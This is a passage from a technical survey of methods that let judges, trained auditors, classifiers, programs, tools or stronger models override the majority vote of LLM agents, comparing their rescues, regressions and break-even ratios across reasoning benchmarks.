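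The judge's 6.70% may be a misprint, though. Yang and colleagues write that AgentAuditor recovered roughly nine points more than the judge on both benchmarks. That matches the published figures for AMC, but those for GSM8K are almost 59 points apart. The judge also beat the vote on GSM8K by 1.2 to 2.6 points in all five multi-agent systems they tested. With a ratio of 0.64, that would be possible only if outvoted correct answers were more common than correct majorities. If the gap was nine points, the judge recovered about 56% and had a ratio of about 5.4. AgentAuditor would still be well ahead, but the judge would have done much better than the 6.70% suggests.

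In the same five systems, AgentAuditor scored an average of 2.7 to 3.6 points higher than the vote over four benchmarks, while the judge scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher. All the agents were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains were smaller with stronger agents. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose vote was already right at least 92% of the time.

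For the two question-answering benchmarks, MuSiQue and TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues also published how often each arbiter overrode the vote. The last two columns are estimates based on their percentages.

| | Right on disputed questions | Disputed questions overridden | Overrides that were right | Correct majorities lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSiQue (break-even 1.2)** | | | | | |
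| Plain judge | 25.7% | 49.2% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.4 |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 28.8% | 41.5% | 21.0% | 18% | 2.4 |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 31.9% | 50.3% | 25.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| **TriviaQA (break-even 2.4)** | | | | | |
| Plain judge | 41.5% | 45.7% | 29.8% | 28% | 1.9 |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 46.1% | 28.0% | 28.4% | 11% | 3.4 |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 50.7% | 25.6% | 38.8% | 5% | 10 |

On MuSiQue, the judge's ratio was barely above break-even, and its overall gain of 0.66 points could easily be due to chance. On TriviaQA, the ratio was below break-even, and the judge lowered accuracy.

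The untrained AgentAuditor was more accurate than the majority vote on both benchmarks, so comparing solutions at the points where they diverge helps even without special training. On TriviaQA, its overrides were right slightly less often than the judge's, yet it raised accuracy while the judge lowered it. This is because AgentAuditor overturned far fewer correct majority answers, and more of its failed overrides replaced one wrong answer with another.

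After training, the auditor overrode the majority slightly less often on TriviaQA but more often on MuSiQue, where the majority is usually wrong and overriding it risks less. Training therefore didn't simply make the auditor more cautious. Its decisions still depended partly on the order of the branches. When Yang and colleagues shuffled them, 11.9% of the trained auditor's decisions changed on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA, although overall accuracy moved by less than a percentage point.

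### ARBITER-Delta

ARBITER-Delta collects more answers from the model that produced the original ones, rather than asking a model which solution is better. It overrides the vote only if the new answers favour the runner-up strongly enough to make up for its smaller number of votes.

The model first solves the problem 24 times in the ordinary way. For each leading group of solutions, it then writes one sentence describing the interpretation of the question behind them: what is being asked, which things and units are involved, and what operations connect them. In the pizza problem, the descriptions might differ on whether Kate is eating.

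The system next gathers two kinds of new solutions. In about 24 "framed" solutions, the model must state its own reading of the question before solving it. In about four "guided" solutions, the model gets an earlier reading as a hypothesis and must confirm or reject it by solving the problem again.

For each kind of solution, the system counts how many support the majority answer (1) and the runner-up (2). The counts are b for ordinary solutions, f for framed and g for guided. The score is:

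Δ = log((b₂ + 1) / (b₁ + 1)) + r_f × log((f₂ + 1) / (f₁ + 1)) + r_g × log((g₂ + 1) / (g₁ + 1))

The first term represents the vote and is negative when the runner-up has fewer votes, so the runner-up starts at a disadvantage. The other two terms add the new evidence. Adding 1 to every count avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The factors r_f and r_g are the shares of framed and guided attempts that ended in one of the two leading answers. If half of the framed attempts gave another answer or no usable answer, the framed evidence would count for half as much. The system chooses the runner-up if Δ is above zero and otherwise keeps the majority answer. It doesn't need an answer key or a tuned threshold.

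Cai and colleagues work through a case in which the majority is wrong, setting both factors to 1 for simplicity:

| Solutions | For the majority answer | For the runner-up | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18 | 4 | log(5/19) = −1.335 |
| Framed | 8 | 13 | log(14/9) = 0.442 |
| Guided | 0 | 4 | log(5/1) = 1.609 |
| Total | 26 | 21 | 0.716 |

The score is positive, so the runner-up wins. If 21 of 24 framed attempts gave one of the two leading answers, r_f would be 0.875 and the score would still be 0.66.

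A simple count of all 47 solutions would have kept the wrong answer, 26 to 21. The four guided solutions decide the case because the formula uses the ratio within each kind of evidence, however many solutions there are. Cai and colleagues chose this because solutions from one model share mistakes, so a source shouldn't gain influence just by being larger. But this choice makes the result sensitive to a very small sample. If one of the four guided solutions had supported the majority answer instead, the last term would have dropped to 0.693 and the total to −0.2, and the wrong answer would have stayed.

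### What ARBITER-Delta gained

ARBITER-Delta's 78 rescues and 35 regressions came from tests of three models on three mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose in eight of the nine combinations and stayed the same in the other. The runner-up answer was right on 273 of the questions that the vote got wrong, so the system rescued 29% of the questions it could have.

The largest gain was 3 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, where the vote was right only 51.6% of the time. The gain for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K was 0.3 points. The system overrode the vote 16 times there, recovering nine of the 36 outvoted correct answers (25%) and spoiling five of the 680 correct majorities (0.7%). The recovery rate was therefore 34 times the spoiling rate, and it needed to be 19 times as high to break even. Even a very selective arbiter has little to gain when the vote is already so accurate.

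Cai and colleagues had tried many ideas on these GSM8K questions before, so the other eight combinations are a fairer test. In those, there were 69 rescues and 30 regressions.

ARBITER-Delta needs more than twice as many solutions as the original vote. Using the extra computation for more ordinary solutions doesn't seem to be a good alternative. When Cai and colleagues raised the number of ordinary solutions from 24 to 56 on GSM8K, the vote's accuracy stayed the same for one model and fell slightly for the other two.

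### Corrections that made the vote worse

Most of the other methods that Cai and colleagues tried lowered accuracy. The table shows several of them on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B.

| Rule | Overrides | Rescues | Regressions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the guided solutions' answer | 215 | 6 | 176 | −170 |
| Solve again after comparing two readings | 172 | 16 | 131 | −115 |
| Use a reviewed answer whenever it differs | 173 | 4 | 150 | −146 |
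| Judge summaries of the competing answers | 42 | 7 | 29 | −22 |
| Hold a tournament between the answers | 10 | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| ARBITER-Delta | 16 | 9 | 5 | +4 |

The first and last rows are the most useful to compare. Replacing the vote with guided solutions made the results far worse, but the system gained four answers when guided solutions were one term in a score that also included the vote. A model given a wrong reading as a hypothesis will often accept it, so guided solutions are poor answers on their own, though they can still help when they agree with other evidence.

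Asking the model to pick the right group of solutions also did much worse than voting. On 242 disputed questions, the vote was right 78.1% of the time, while versions of this judge scored between 43.0% and 61.6%. A neural network trained on the relationships between groups of solutions learned how they were organised but not which were correct. Its scores were almost the same whether the runner-up was right or wrong.

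The vote count was a better guide. When the runner-up was right, the majority's median lead over it was about a third of the votes, compared with 92% when the majority was right. At its best setting, a rule based only on these counts gained four answers, as many as ARBITER-Delta on the same benchmark. An arbiter's skill in overriding the majority may therefore come partly from recognising close votes.

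Ma and Zhang tested a simpler cautious rule with three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. After a vote among 16 solutions from one model, the same model produced eight more. The rule replaced the majority answer if at least five of those eight agreed on a different one. This raised accuracy by 0.74 points. Requiring six reduced the gain to 0.15 points, and requiring seven or eight led to no overrides.

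The rule rarely did harm, but it also rarely overrode the vote. When the vote was wrong, the eight new solutions failed to agree on an answer about 60% of the time and supported the same wrong answer 31% of the time. They led to an override in only 4.5% of these cases. More attempts by the same model mostly repeat the same disagreement or mistake, which may be why ARBITER-Delta changes the prompt.

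### Minority Sentinel

The third system, from He and colleagues, evaluates how the agents argued and gives little weight to whether their reasoning is correct. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to act as a rigorous auditor, Gemini 2.0 Flash as a balanced analyst, and Claude Haiku 4.5 as an intuitive challenger. The agents answered separately and then debated for two rounds, stating each time whether they had changed their minds and why.

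For each of the 686 two-to-one splits among the 1,754 questions, the system records 22 features of the debate:

- Ten describe the agents' behaviour, such as whether the minority held its position throughout, whether each side brought new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes, including how many different answers the agents gave at the start.
- Eight are ratings by GPT-4o, which reads the debate without the answer key. It scores both sides' reasoning from 1 to 5 and notes, for example, whether the minority found an error and how many agents changed sides without a real reason.

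Every case is a two-to-one split, so the margin is always one vote and there are always two final answers. At least these two vote features can't help, because they are the same in every case.

A classifier called LightGBM then estimates the probability that the minority is right. It combines many small decision trees, which sort cases by their features, and each tree is trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. He and colleagues chose it because it isn't a language model and so shouldn't share the agents' misconceptions. The most influential features were the numbers of endorsements. The classifier was more likely to favour the minority when its reasoning received almost as many endorsements as the majority's.

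The system overrides the vote only if this probability exceeds a threshold. For each benchmark, He and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest gain while preserving at least 95% of correct majorities. The thresholds ranged from 0.60 on GSM8K to 0.94 on WinoGrande.

| | Splits | Minority right | Rescues | Regressions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 8.03 |
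| ARC-Challenge | 33 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 5.21 |
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 1.43 |
| MMLU-STEM | 236 | 49 | 16 | 7 | 1.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 115 | 54 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| WinoGrande | 150 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **All** | **686** | **175** | **39** | **9** | **1.71** |

When GPT-4o judged the same debates as a plain judge, it rescued 70 outvoted correct answers but overturned 94 correct majority answers. Minority Sentinel was right 81% of the time when it overrode the majority, but it recovered only 22% of the outvoted correct answers.

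The system's largest gains did not come where it had the most opportunities to correct the majority. On CommonsenseQA, the minority was right almost as often as the majority, yet the system recovered only three of the 54 correct answers that had been outvoted. In a debate, an agent can clearly point out an arithmetic error. But two answers about everyday life may both sound reasonable, and then the agents' behaviour provides little evidence of which is right.

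The gain of 8 points on GSM8K may not carry over to other systems. The vote after the debate scored only 70.8% there, while a single copy of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.1% in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Either the 137 selected questions were unusually hard or the debate lowered accuracy, and both would leave the arbiter more errors than usual to correct.

### How much to trust the thresholds

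He and colleagues trained the classifier on four-fifths of the splits at a time and made predictions for the remaining fifth, so it never made a prediction for a debate it had been trained on. But they used those predictions both to choose the thresholds and to report the results. With only 33 splits on ARC-Challenge, for instance, the best of 91 possible thresholds will look good partly by luck, a risk they acknowledge.

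With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain fell from 1.71 to 1.08 points, and even that was the best result any single threshold gave on the same predictions. But there was a gain at every threshold between 0.61 and 0.95, and in all 20 repeated training runs with different random seeds.

By He and colleagues' count, either the majority or the minority is right, so overriding the majority should improve accuracy whenever the minority's true chance of being right is above 50%. But thresholds of 0.60 or less gave no overall gain, so the classifier's probabilities were too high, and a user who took them at face value would have overridden the majority too often.

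The ratings from GPT-4o also weaken the claim that the system escapes the shared errors of language models. But Minority Sentinel still gained 1.43 points without them, with 32 rescues and seven regressions. The ten behavioural features alone gained 1.25 points, and the ratings alone only 0.57.

### Caution and selectivity

The table shows one setting for each of the three systems. The agents and questions differ between systems, so each ratio should be compared only with its own break-even ratio.

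| | AgentAuditor | ARBITER-Delta | Minority Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Steps just after solutions diverge | New solutions from the same model | Agents' behaviour in a debate |
| What decides | A trained language model | A fixed formula | Decision trees |
| Needs an answer key | For training | No | For training and thresholds |
| Setting | TriviaQA | GSM8K with Qwen3-4B | Six benchmarks |
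| Outvoted answers recovered | 48% | 25% | 22% |
| Correct majorities lost | about 5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Ratio | 10 | 34 | 13 |
| Break-even ratio | 2.4 | 19 | 2.9 |

All three are well above break-even, but overriding less often than a plain judge does not by itself explain this. If the system had cancelled half of GPT-4o's overrides in the debates at random, we would expect 35 rescues and 47 regressions. The loss would be half as large, but it would still be a loss, because random cancellation leaves the ratio of rescues to regressions unchanged. Caution improves that ratio if the arbiter gives up its worst overrides first. Ma and Zhang make the related point that a method may cause fewer regressions only because it changes fewer answers.

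An arbiter can also be too cautious about overriding the vote. Minority Sentinel left 136 outvoted correct answers uncorrected. On MuSiQue, the trained AgentAuditor overrode the vote on half of all disputed questions and gained 4.4 points. A rule that intervened only in the clearest cases would probably have gained less. How often an arbiter should override the vote depends on how reliable the vote is. It should switch when all the evidence, including the votes, makes another answer more likely to be right.

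### Why plain judges failed here but not elsewhere

Ji and colleagues found that a plain judge beat the vote by about five points, while the judges here mostly helped little or made results worse. The number of candidates can't explain the difference, because Ji and colleagues' judge had its largest advantage in small pools, so judges with only three agents to assess should have done especially well.

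The strength of the vote explains more about when judges succeed. Ji and colleagues' judge also lost to the vote on questions where more than 62.5% of the candidates were right. Three-quarters of He and colleagues' splits were two-to-one with a correct majority, so two-thirds of the candidates were right, which is above that threshold. One of Cai and colleagues' few successful judges, which saw only the question and the competing answers, raised accuracy from 64.7% to 70.6% on 119 questions chosen because the runner-up had strong support. But a weak vote isn't enough for a judge to succeed. Yang and colleagues' judge gained almost nothing on disputed MuSiQue questions, even though the vote was right only a quarter of the time.

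Debate before the decision probably makes judging harder. If an agent has a clearly better argument, the others may accept it and end the dispute. The minorities that remain have failed to persuade anyone in two rounds. GPT-4o-mini may also have kept its answer because it was prompted to resist conformity as part of its role. Ji and colleagues' judge, by contrast, read independent solutions in random order, without being told how many agents supported each answer.

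He and colleagues attribute their judge's failure to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the agents. That would explain why the judge missed 105 of the 175 outvoted correct answers, but not why it overturned 94 correct majorities, siding with one wrong agent against two right ones. It may have given too much weight to a persistent or confident dissenter. Minority Sentinel made the same kind of mistake in six of its nine regressions, where the wrong minority's arguments resembled those of a correct one. GPT-4o may also have favoured GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family.

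The judges also differed in ability and effort. Yang and colleagues' judge was generally a small model from the same family as the agents, and it wrote an average of only 64 tokens per question, too few to check much of a solution. Ji and colleagues used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode on. AgentAuditor wrote only 105 tokens and did much better than the plain judge, so a short answer can be enough if the judge is asked a narrow question.

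A stronger judge doesn't guarantee an improvement either. When Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-120b choose among the leading answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on their test problems but fell by 1.1 points on their development problems. Adding the votes back in, as Ji and colleagues did with their hybrid rules, may be a cheaper remedy than a larger model.

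## Arbiters with new information: programs, tools and stronger models

A judge that only rereads the candidate answers has little basis for finding the right one if no agent gave it, or if nothing in the reasoning shows which agent did. An arbiter can instead collect evidence that the voters lacked, for example by running a program, searching an encyclopedia or asking a stronger model. With this evidence, the arbiter can give a correct answer that no agent proposed, so the oracle ceiling of the original pool no longer applies.

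A program used as an arbiter can also supply a wrong answer that no agent gave. In the pizza problem, a program would divide 36 slices by 12 and 24 by 8 without error. But if the model that wrote it had counted Kate as an extra eater, the program would do correct arithmetic with the wrong number of people.

### How many errors selection can't reach

Ma and Zhang tested three open models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, on 30 problems from each of five mathematics contests from 2025 and 2026. A vote among 16 responses was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was therefore among the responses only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so even a perfect judge choosing among them could not have corrected the other 57% of wrong votes.

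Adding more models to the pool raises the limit on the accuracy an arbiter can reach by choosing among their answers, but no model answers some questions correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 problems from MATH-500 to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would miss only 2.1%, so pairwise correlations can make the limit look higher than it is.

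An arbiter with new evidence can also change unanimous answers, so M in the break-even test becomes the number of all the questions the vote got right, and m the number it got wrong. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, M / m is 78.4 / 21.6, or 3.6. To improve on the vote, an arbiter must correct wrong answers at more than 3.6 times the rate at which it overturns right ones.

### Running programs

Ma and Zhang had each model write eight Python programs per problem. The prompt required each program to compute the answer, for example by exhaustive search or exact arithmetic, and they discarded programs that only printed a number. They replaced the majority answer if enough of the eight programs agreed on a different one. The table gives rescues and regressions per 100 cases.

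| Programs that had to agree | Rescues | Regressions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 | +2.15 |
| 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 | +2.59 |
| 7 of 8 | 2.52 | 0 | +2.52 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.70 | 0 | +1.70 |

At the lowest threshold, the programs corrected about 13% of the wrong votes and made about 0.9% of the right ones wrong, a ratio of roughly 15, well above the 3.6 needed. Adding eight more ordinary responses from the same model gained at most 0.74 points under the same rule.

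The programs did better mainly because they repeated the original mistake less often. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight extra responses supported the same wrong answer 31% of the time, while at least five of the eight programs did so 11% of the time. The programs' main weakness was that many produced no usable answer. In 29% of the wrong votes, fewer than five programs worked, and in 67% at least one of the eight failed, which ruled out a unanimous override.

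Writing a program might help by making the model approach the problem differently. To separate this from the effect of running the code, Ma and Zhang took programs written by gpt-oss-20b and either ran them or asked the model to predict their output. The test used an earlier set of questions and a looser agreement rule. Running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predicted outputs never overrode the vote. Running the code therefore seems to matter, although all 15 overrides came from only five questions.

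The 1,350 cases in the main results also come from only 150 problems, because each of the three models had three separate votes on each problem. The three votes shared one set of programs, so a single good set could produce three rescues. When all eight programs had to agree, they overrode about 24 votes, on only eight distinct questions. The zeros in the table are weak evidence that unanimous programs are safe, because seeing no regressions on eight independent questions is compatible with a true regression rate as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

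In programming tasks, the candidates are programs, so a system can compare what they do. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) runs every candidate on the same test inputs, groups those with identical outputs and favours candidates in large groups. This requires no known correct outputs, but it is still a vote, so it can favour wrong programs when most candidates share a bug. The inputs also have to expose the differences between programs. The benchmark's own test inputs worked much better than random ones, even when the researchers added more random inputs.

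A system can also combine execution with ordinary votes. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model turns the calculations in each solution into Python and checks them against the results of running the code. Solutions that pass get a larger weight in the vote. The others still count once each, so a correct solution keeps its vote even if its check fails for a technical reason.

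### Stronger models and the fair baseline

Ma and Zhang's third source of evidence was another model. This helper answered each problem eight times, and if enough of the responses agreed, their answer replaced the base model's majority answer. Used alone with 16 responses, R1-8B scored 69.6%, gpt-oss-20b 81.3% and Qwen3-30B 84.2%. The table shows the results in percentage points for all six pairings, with a threshold of five out of eight.

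| Base model | Helper | Change from the base model alone | Change from the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | +7.11 | −4.67 |
| R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | +14.00 | −0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | +4.67 | +1.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b | R1-8B | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | R1-8B | −1.56 | −1.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fair comparison for a stronger helper is the same model working alone, because anyone who can ask Qwen3-30B to correct R1-8B can also ask Qwen3-30B to answer the question. Only one pairing in the table beat that baseline, although the third column makes a stronger helper look very useful. The 95% confidence interval for that pairing's gain runs from −0.67 to +4.44 points, so the gain may be due to chance.

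The combination doesn't save computation either, because this system calls the helper on every question. When gpt-oss-20b helped R1-8B, the combination scored 1.33 points below a simple vote among the same eight helper responses, though that difference could be due to chance. The 16 responses from R1-8B added computation without any visible benefit.

When the helper was the stronger model, requiring more agreement lowered accuracy. With a unanimous Qwen3-30B as helper, R1-8B finished 13.78 points below Qwen3-30B alone, because the system kept the weaker model's answer on nearly every question. When the helper was the weaker model, requiring unanimity worked better than requiring five out of eight. Those combinations finished 0.22 to 0.67 points above the stronger model alone, though such small gains could be due to chance. A stricter threshold keeps the default answer more often, so it helps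 only if that answer is a good one. The unanimous results also depend on very few questions, since more accurate helpers overrode the vote on five distinct questions at that threshold and less accurate ones on two.

Larger pools have the same difficulty. In one of Chen's tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, while choosing the best model for each question would have scored 96.7%. Routers, which pick a model for each question before any model answers, gained almost none of that difference. GPT-5 mini, used as a router and given a summary of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

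A combination can still beat its best member. *Best-of-∞* (2025), which studies votes as the number of samples grows without limit, reports 93.3% on AIME 2025 for a weighted mix of GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning, compared with 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B alone. The difference is one problem out of 30. Using the stronger model alone as the baseline requires knowing which model is stronger, which takes a track record or some labelled questions. But a user with neither would also have trouble choosing the base and the helper.

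### When a tool and the model disagree

If a model answers once with a tool and once without, and the answers differ, the vote is tied one to one. An arbiter then has to find some other reason to prefer one answer.

Always trusting the tool is a poor rule, because a model can misuse a correct result. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* describes a question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. The correct option was that both 98,770 and an equivalent formula were right, and without the tool the model gave this option a probability of 99%. Python then confirmed that the two were equal, but the model switched to an option that gave only the number, again with 99% confidence.

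The paper explains such failures with a formula for how far tool evidence should move a model's belief in the right answer:

revised log-odds = (1 − λ) × log-odds before the tool + λ × log-odds suggested by the tool

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the tool's influence. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 95% for the right answer, and the tool-assisted reasoning gives it only 70%. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.85. With equal weights, the average is 1.90, or 87%, so consulting the tool makes the model less sure of the right answer. The paper proves that the best λ is zero whenever the starting log-odds are at least as high as those expected from the tool.

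This conclusion depends on averaging. If the tool's result were independent evidence and the options were equally likely beforehand, the model should add the log-odds instead. The total would be 3.79, a probability of 98%, and even modest support would help. The theorem therefore describes a model that partly replaces its belief with the tool-assisted one, a mistake a better-designed system might avoid.

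The models tested seem to make this mistake. When Qwen3-Coder-30B's belief in the right answer was stronger than the typical belief after similar tool calls, 15.2% of the calls turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.5% otherwise. Part of that gap is inevitable, since this can only happen when the model already has the right answer. But belief in the right answer also fell from above 50% to below it in 15.3% of these cases, compared with 6.1% when the researchers randomly shuffled the changes in belief among cases.

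An arbiter can't apply the threshold directly, because it doesn't know which answer is right. The paper's arbiter, CASE, uses certainty instead. At the end of each solution, the system reads the probabilities p₁ to p_K that the model gives to the K options, and calculates:

certainty = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

H is the entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and log K when all are equally likely. Suppose the unassisted solution ends with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and the tool-assisted one with 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%. Their certainties are 0.88 and 0.30, so CASE keeps the unassisted answer.

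With a larger budget, CASE adds up the certainties for each answer. While the two sides conflict, it draws another solution from the side that is behind. If they agree but the overall lead is small, it samples the side with the narrower lead. It stops when both sides agree by a large enough margin or when the side due to be sampled next has used up its budget.

The table covers only questions where the first two answers differed. "Kept" is how often CASE chose the unassisted answer when only that answer was right, and "rescued" is how often it chose the tool-assisted answer when only that answer was right.

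| | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81.3% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| Rescued | 51.1% | 70.5% | 57.4% |
| Rescued / wrongly abandoned | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Both answers wrong | 43.7% | 44.7% | 42.2% |
| Coin toss | 28.2% | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| P(True) weights | 27.5% | 29.2% | 20.9% |
| CASE | 37.7% | 39.2% | 34.0% |

CASE was right in well under half of these disputes, but only because both answers were wrong in more than four out of ten. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the published figures imply that always keeping the unassisted answer would have scored about 30%, and always trusting the tool about 27%. CASE beat both fixed rules, which is equivalent here to beating the stronger model alone. P(True), the best measure in the CISC experiments, did worse than a coin toss with two of the three models.

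Over all questions, including those without a dispute, CASE gained between 2.0 and 3.8 points over breaking ties at random. The comparison with P(True) weights on GPQA was inconclusive. CASE needs the model's probabilities for each option, so it suits multiple-choice questions best. In a small test on 170 mathematics problems with open answers, it gained 1.7 points over the vote.

Checking a model's certainty won't catch every misuse of a tool. The researchers collected wrong tool-assisted solutions in which the tool's output contradicted the final answer or was irrelevant to it. In 98.2% of these, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 80%.

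The way a prompt presents outside evidence also affects how often models change their answers. In another experiment, the researchers gave models a false clue about questions they had answered correctly and confidently. The clue changed an average of 49.8% of the answers when it was presented as a tool's output, and 69.2% when it was presented as something the model's earlier reasoning might have missed. A warning that tools can be wrong cut the first figure to 19.1%. A judge whose prompt introduces new evidence as a correction may therefore cause more regressions than one whose prompt describes the evidence's source and possible errors.

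### When a verifier's verdict can change a vote

If a verifier's verdict replaces one of seven votes, it can change the winner only when the original result is four to three. A five-to-two result becomes four to three at worst, so the winner stays the same however good the verifier is. This holds whether or not the voters are independent.

Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, studied these close cases. One model answered each question seven times, and Shu used the answer key to turn each response into a vote of "right" or "wrong". Shu then replaced one of the seven votes with a "right" or "wrong" vote from a second model, the verifier. The method can't be used outside an experiment because it needs the answer key, but it isolates the effect of a single verdict.

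A verdict can rescue the result when three of the seven votes are right, and spoil it when four are. In both cases, it has to replace one of the four votes on the winning side, which happens with probability 4/7 if the replaced vote is random. The average change in accuracy over the close cases is therefore:

change = 4/7 × [q₃ × a₃ − q₄ × (1 − a₄)]

Here q₃ and q₄ are the shares of close cases with three and four correct votes, and a₃ and a₄ are the verifier's accuracy in each group. The change is positive if a₃ / (1 − a₄) is greater than q₄ / q₃. This is the same break-even test as before. The left side is the verifier's rate of correcting narrow wrong majorities divided by its rate of rejecting narrow correct ones.

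Shu tried four pairs of models, two on MATH-500 and two on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The last column shows the change in close cases multiplied by how often those cases occurred.

| Voting model and verifier | Verifier's overall accuracy | Accuracy in close cases | Close cases | Change in close cases (points) | Change overall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (maths) | 86.1% | 86.4% | 59 of 570 | +24.2 | +2.5 |
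| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-4o-mini (maths) | 63.2% | 54.9% | 51 of 380 | −11.2 | −1.5 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, gpt-4.1-mini (code) | 87.0% | 35.7% | 14 of 248 | −24.5 | −1.4 |
| doubao-1-5-lite, gpt-5.4 (code) | 98.8% | 97.2% | 36 of 240 | +17.5 | +2.6 |

In the second row, 38 of the 51 narrow majorities were right, so the verifier needed a ratio above 2.9, but its actual ratio was 1.1. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because, in the third row, the verifier was about as accurate as the voters across all questions but wrong on most of those where its vote could matter. That row covers only 14 close cases from nine problems, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

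An extra response from the voting model is especially weak evidence when the vote is close. For gpt-4o-mini, such responses were right 65.4% of the time overall but only 44.1% of the time after four-to-three votes, and the net gain was zero. This is roughly what we should expect, because close votes tend to occur on questions the model gets right about half the time. Using a majority of 17 other responses as the replacement vote didn't reliably help either.

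The harm was much smaller under ordinary voting, where the verifier contributes its own answer instead of a verdict. With gpt-4o-mini as the verifier, the loss shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9, and the remaining loss could be due to chance. A weak verifier's wrong answer rarely wins because usually few voters chose it, whereas a wrong verdict always counts against the correct answer. The strong verifier still gained 15.0 points in the cases it could change, which now included those with a two-vote lead. Shu's results therefore support having a weak verifier propose an answer instead of judging the existing ones.

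### Deciding when more deliberation is worth its cost

If extra evidence can change only some decisions, collecting it for every question wastes money and risks regressions. Extra deliberation is worthwhile when:

(chance of a rescue − chance of a regression) × value of a right answer > cost

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) estimates when this is likely to hold for debate. A single agent answers the question, argues against its own answer, and then states its confidence in both positions. Software extracts 41 features from the text, such as the number of hedging words, sentence complexity and the stated confidence. A small neural network turns these into a score between 0 and 1, and a debate starts if the score is below 0.7. Two agents then argue for up to five rounds, and a judge decides.

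The main tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash on three text benchmarks and three that ask about images. The network's training data came from two other datasets, so setting the thresholds required no labelled questions from the benchmarks. The last two columns show the extra tokens used per extra correct answer, compared with one agent.

| | One agent | Always debate | iMAD | Tokens per extra right answer, always debate | Tokens per extra right answer, iMAD |
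|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 64,000 | 12,000 |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 96,000 | 10,000 |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 55,000 | 3,000 |
| OKVQA (images) | 88.3% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 391,000 | 33,000 |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 77.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 187,000 | 33,000 |
| ScienceQA (images) | 86.0% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 149,000 | 24,000 |

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, debating every question corrected 11.9% of all answers and changed 6.6% from right to wrong. iMAD debated only 13.5% of the questions, which corrected 7.1% of all answers and changed 1.7% from right to wrong. It therefore reached about the same accuracy with a third of the tokens. A simpler system that started a debate whenever the agent's stated confidence was below 0.8 scored 79.2%.

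There are reasons for some caution about the 13.5-point gain on GSM8K. A single Gemini agent scored only 71.3% there, well below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in Choi and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens. Without the instruction to argue against its own answer, the system scored 77.6% instead of 84.8%, so more than half of the gain depended on that instruction. The gain on GSM8K was only 6.1 points with GPT-5 nano and 3.4 with Qwen 3.0.

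The network learns from whether the first answer was right, not from whether a debate would have fixed it. It therefore relies on signs of hesitation and can miss a mistake that is stated fluently and confidently. On MMLU, iMAD fixed 3.4% of all answers through debate but skipped debates that would have fixed another 3.5%.
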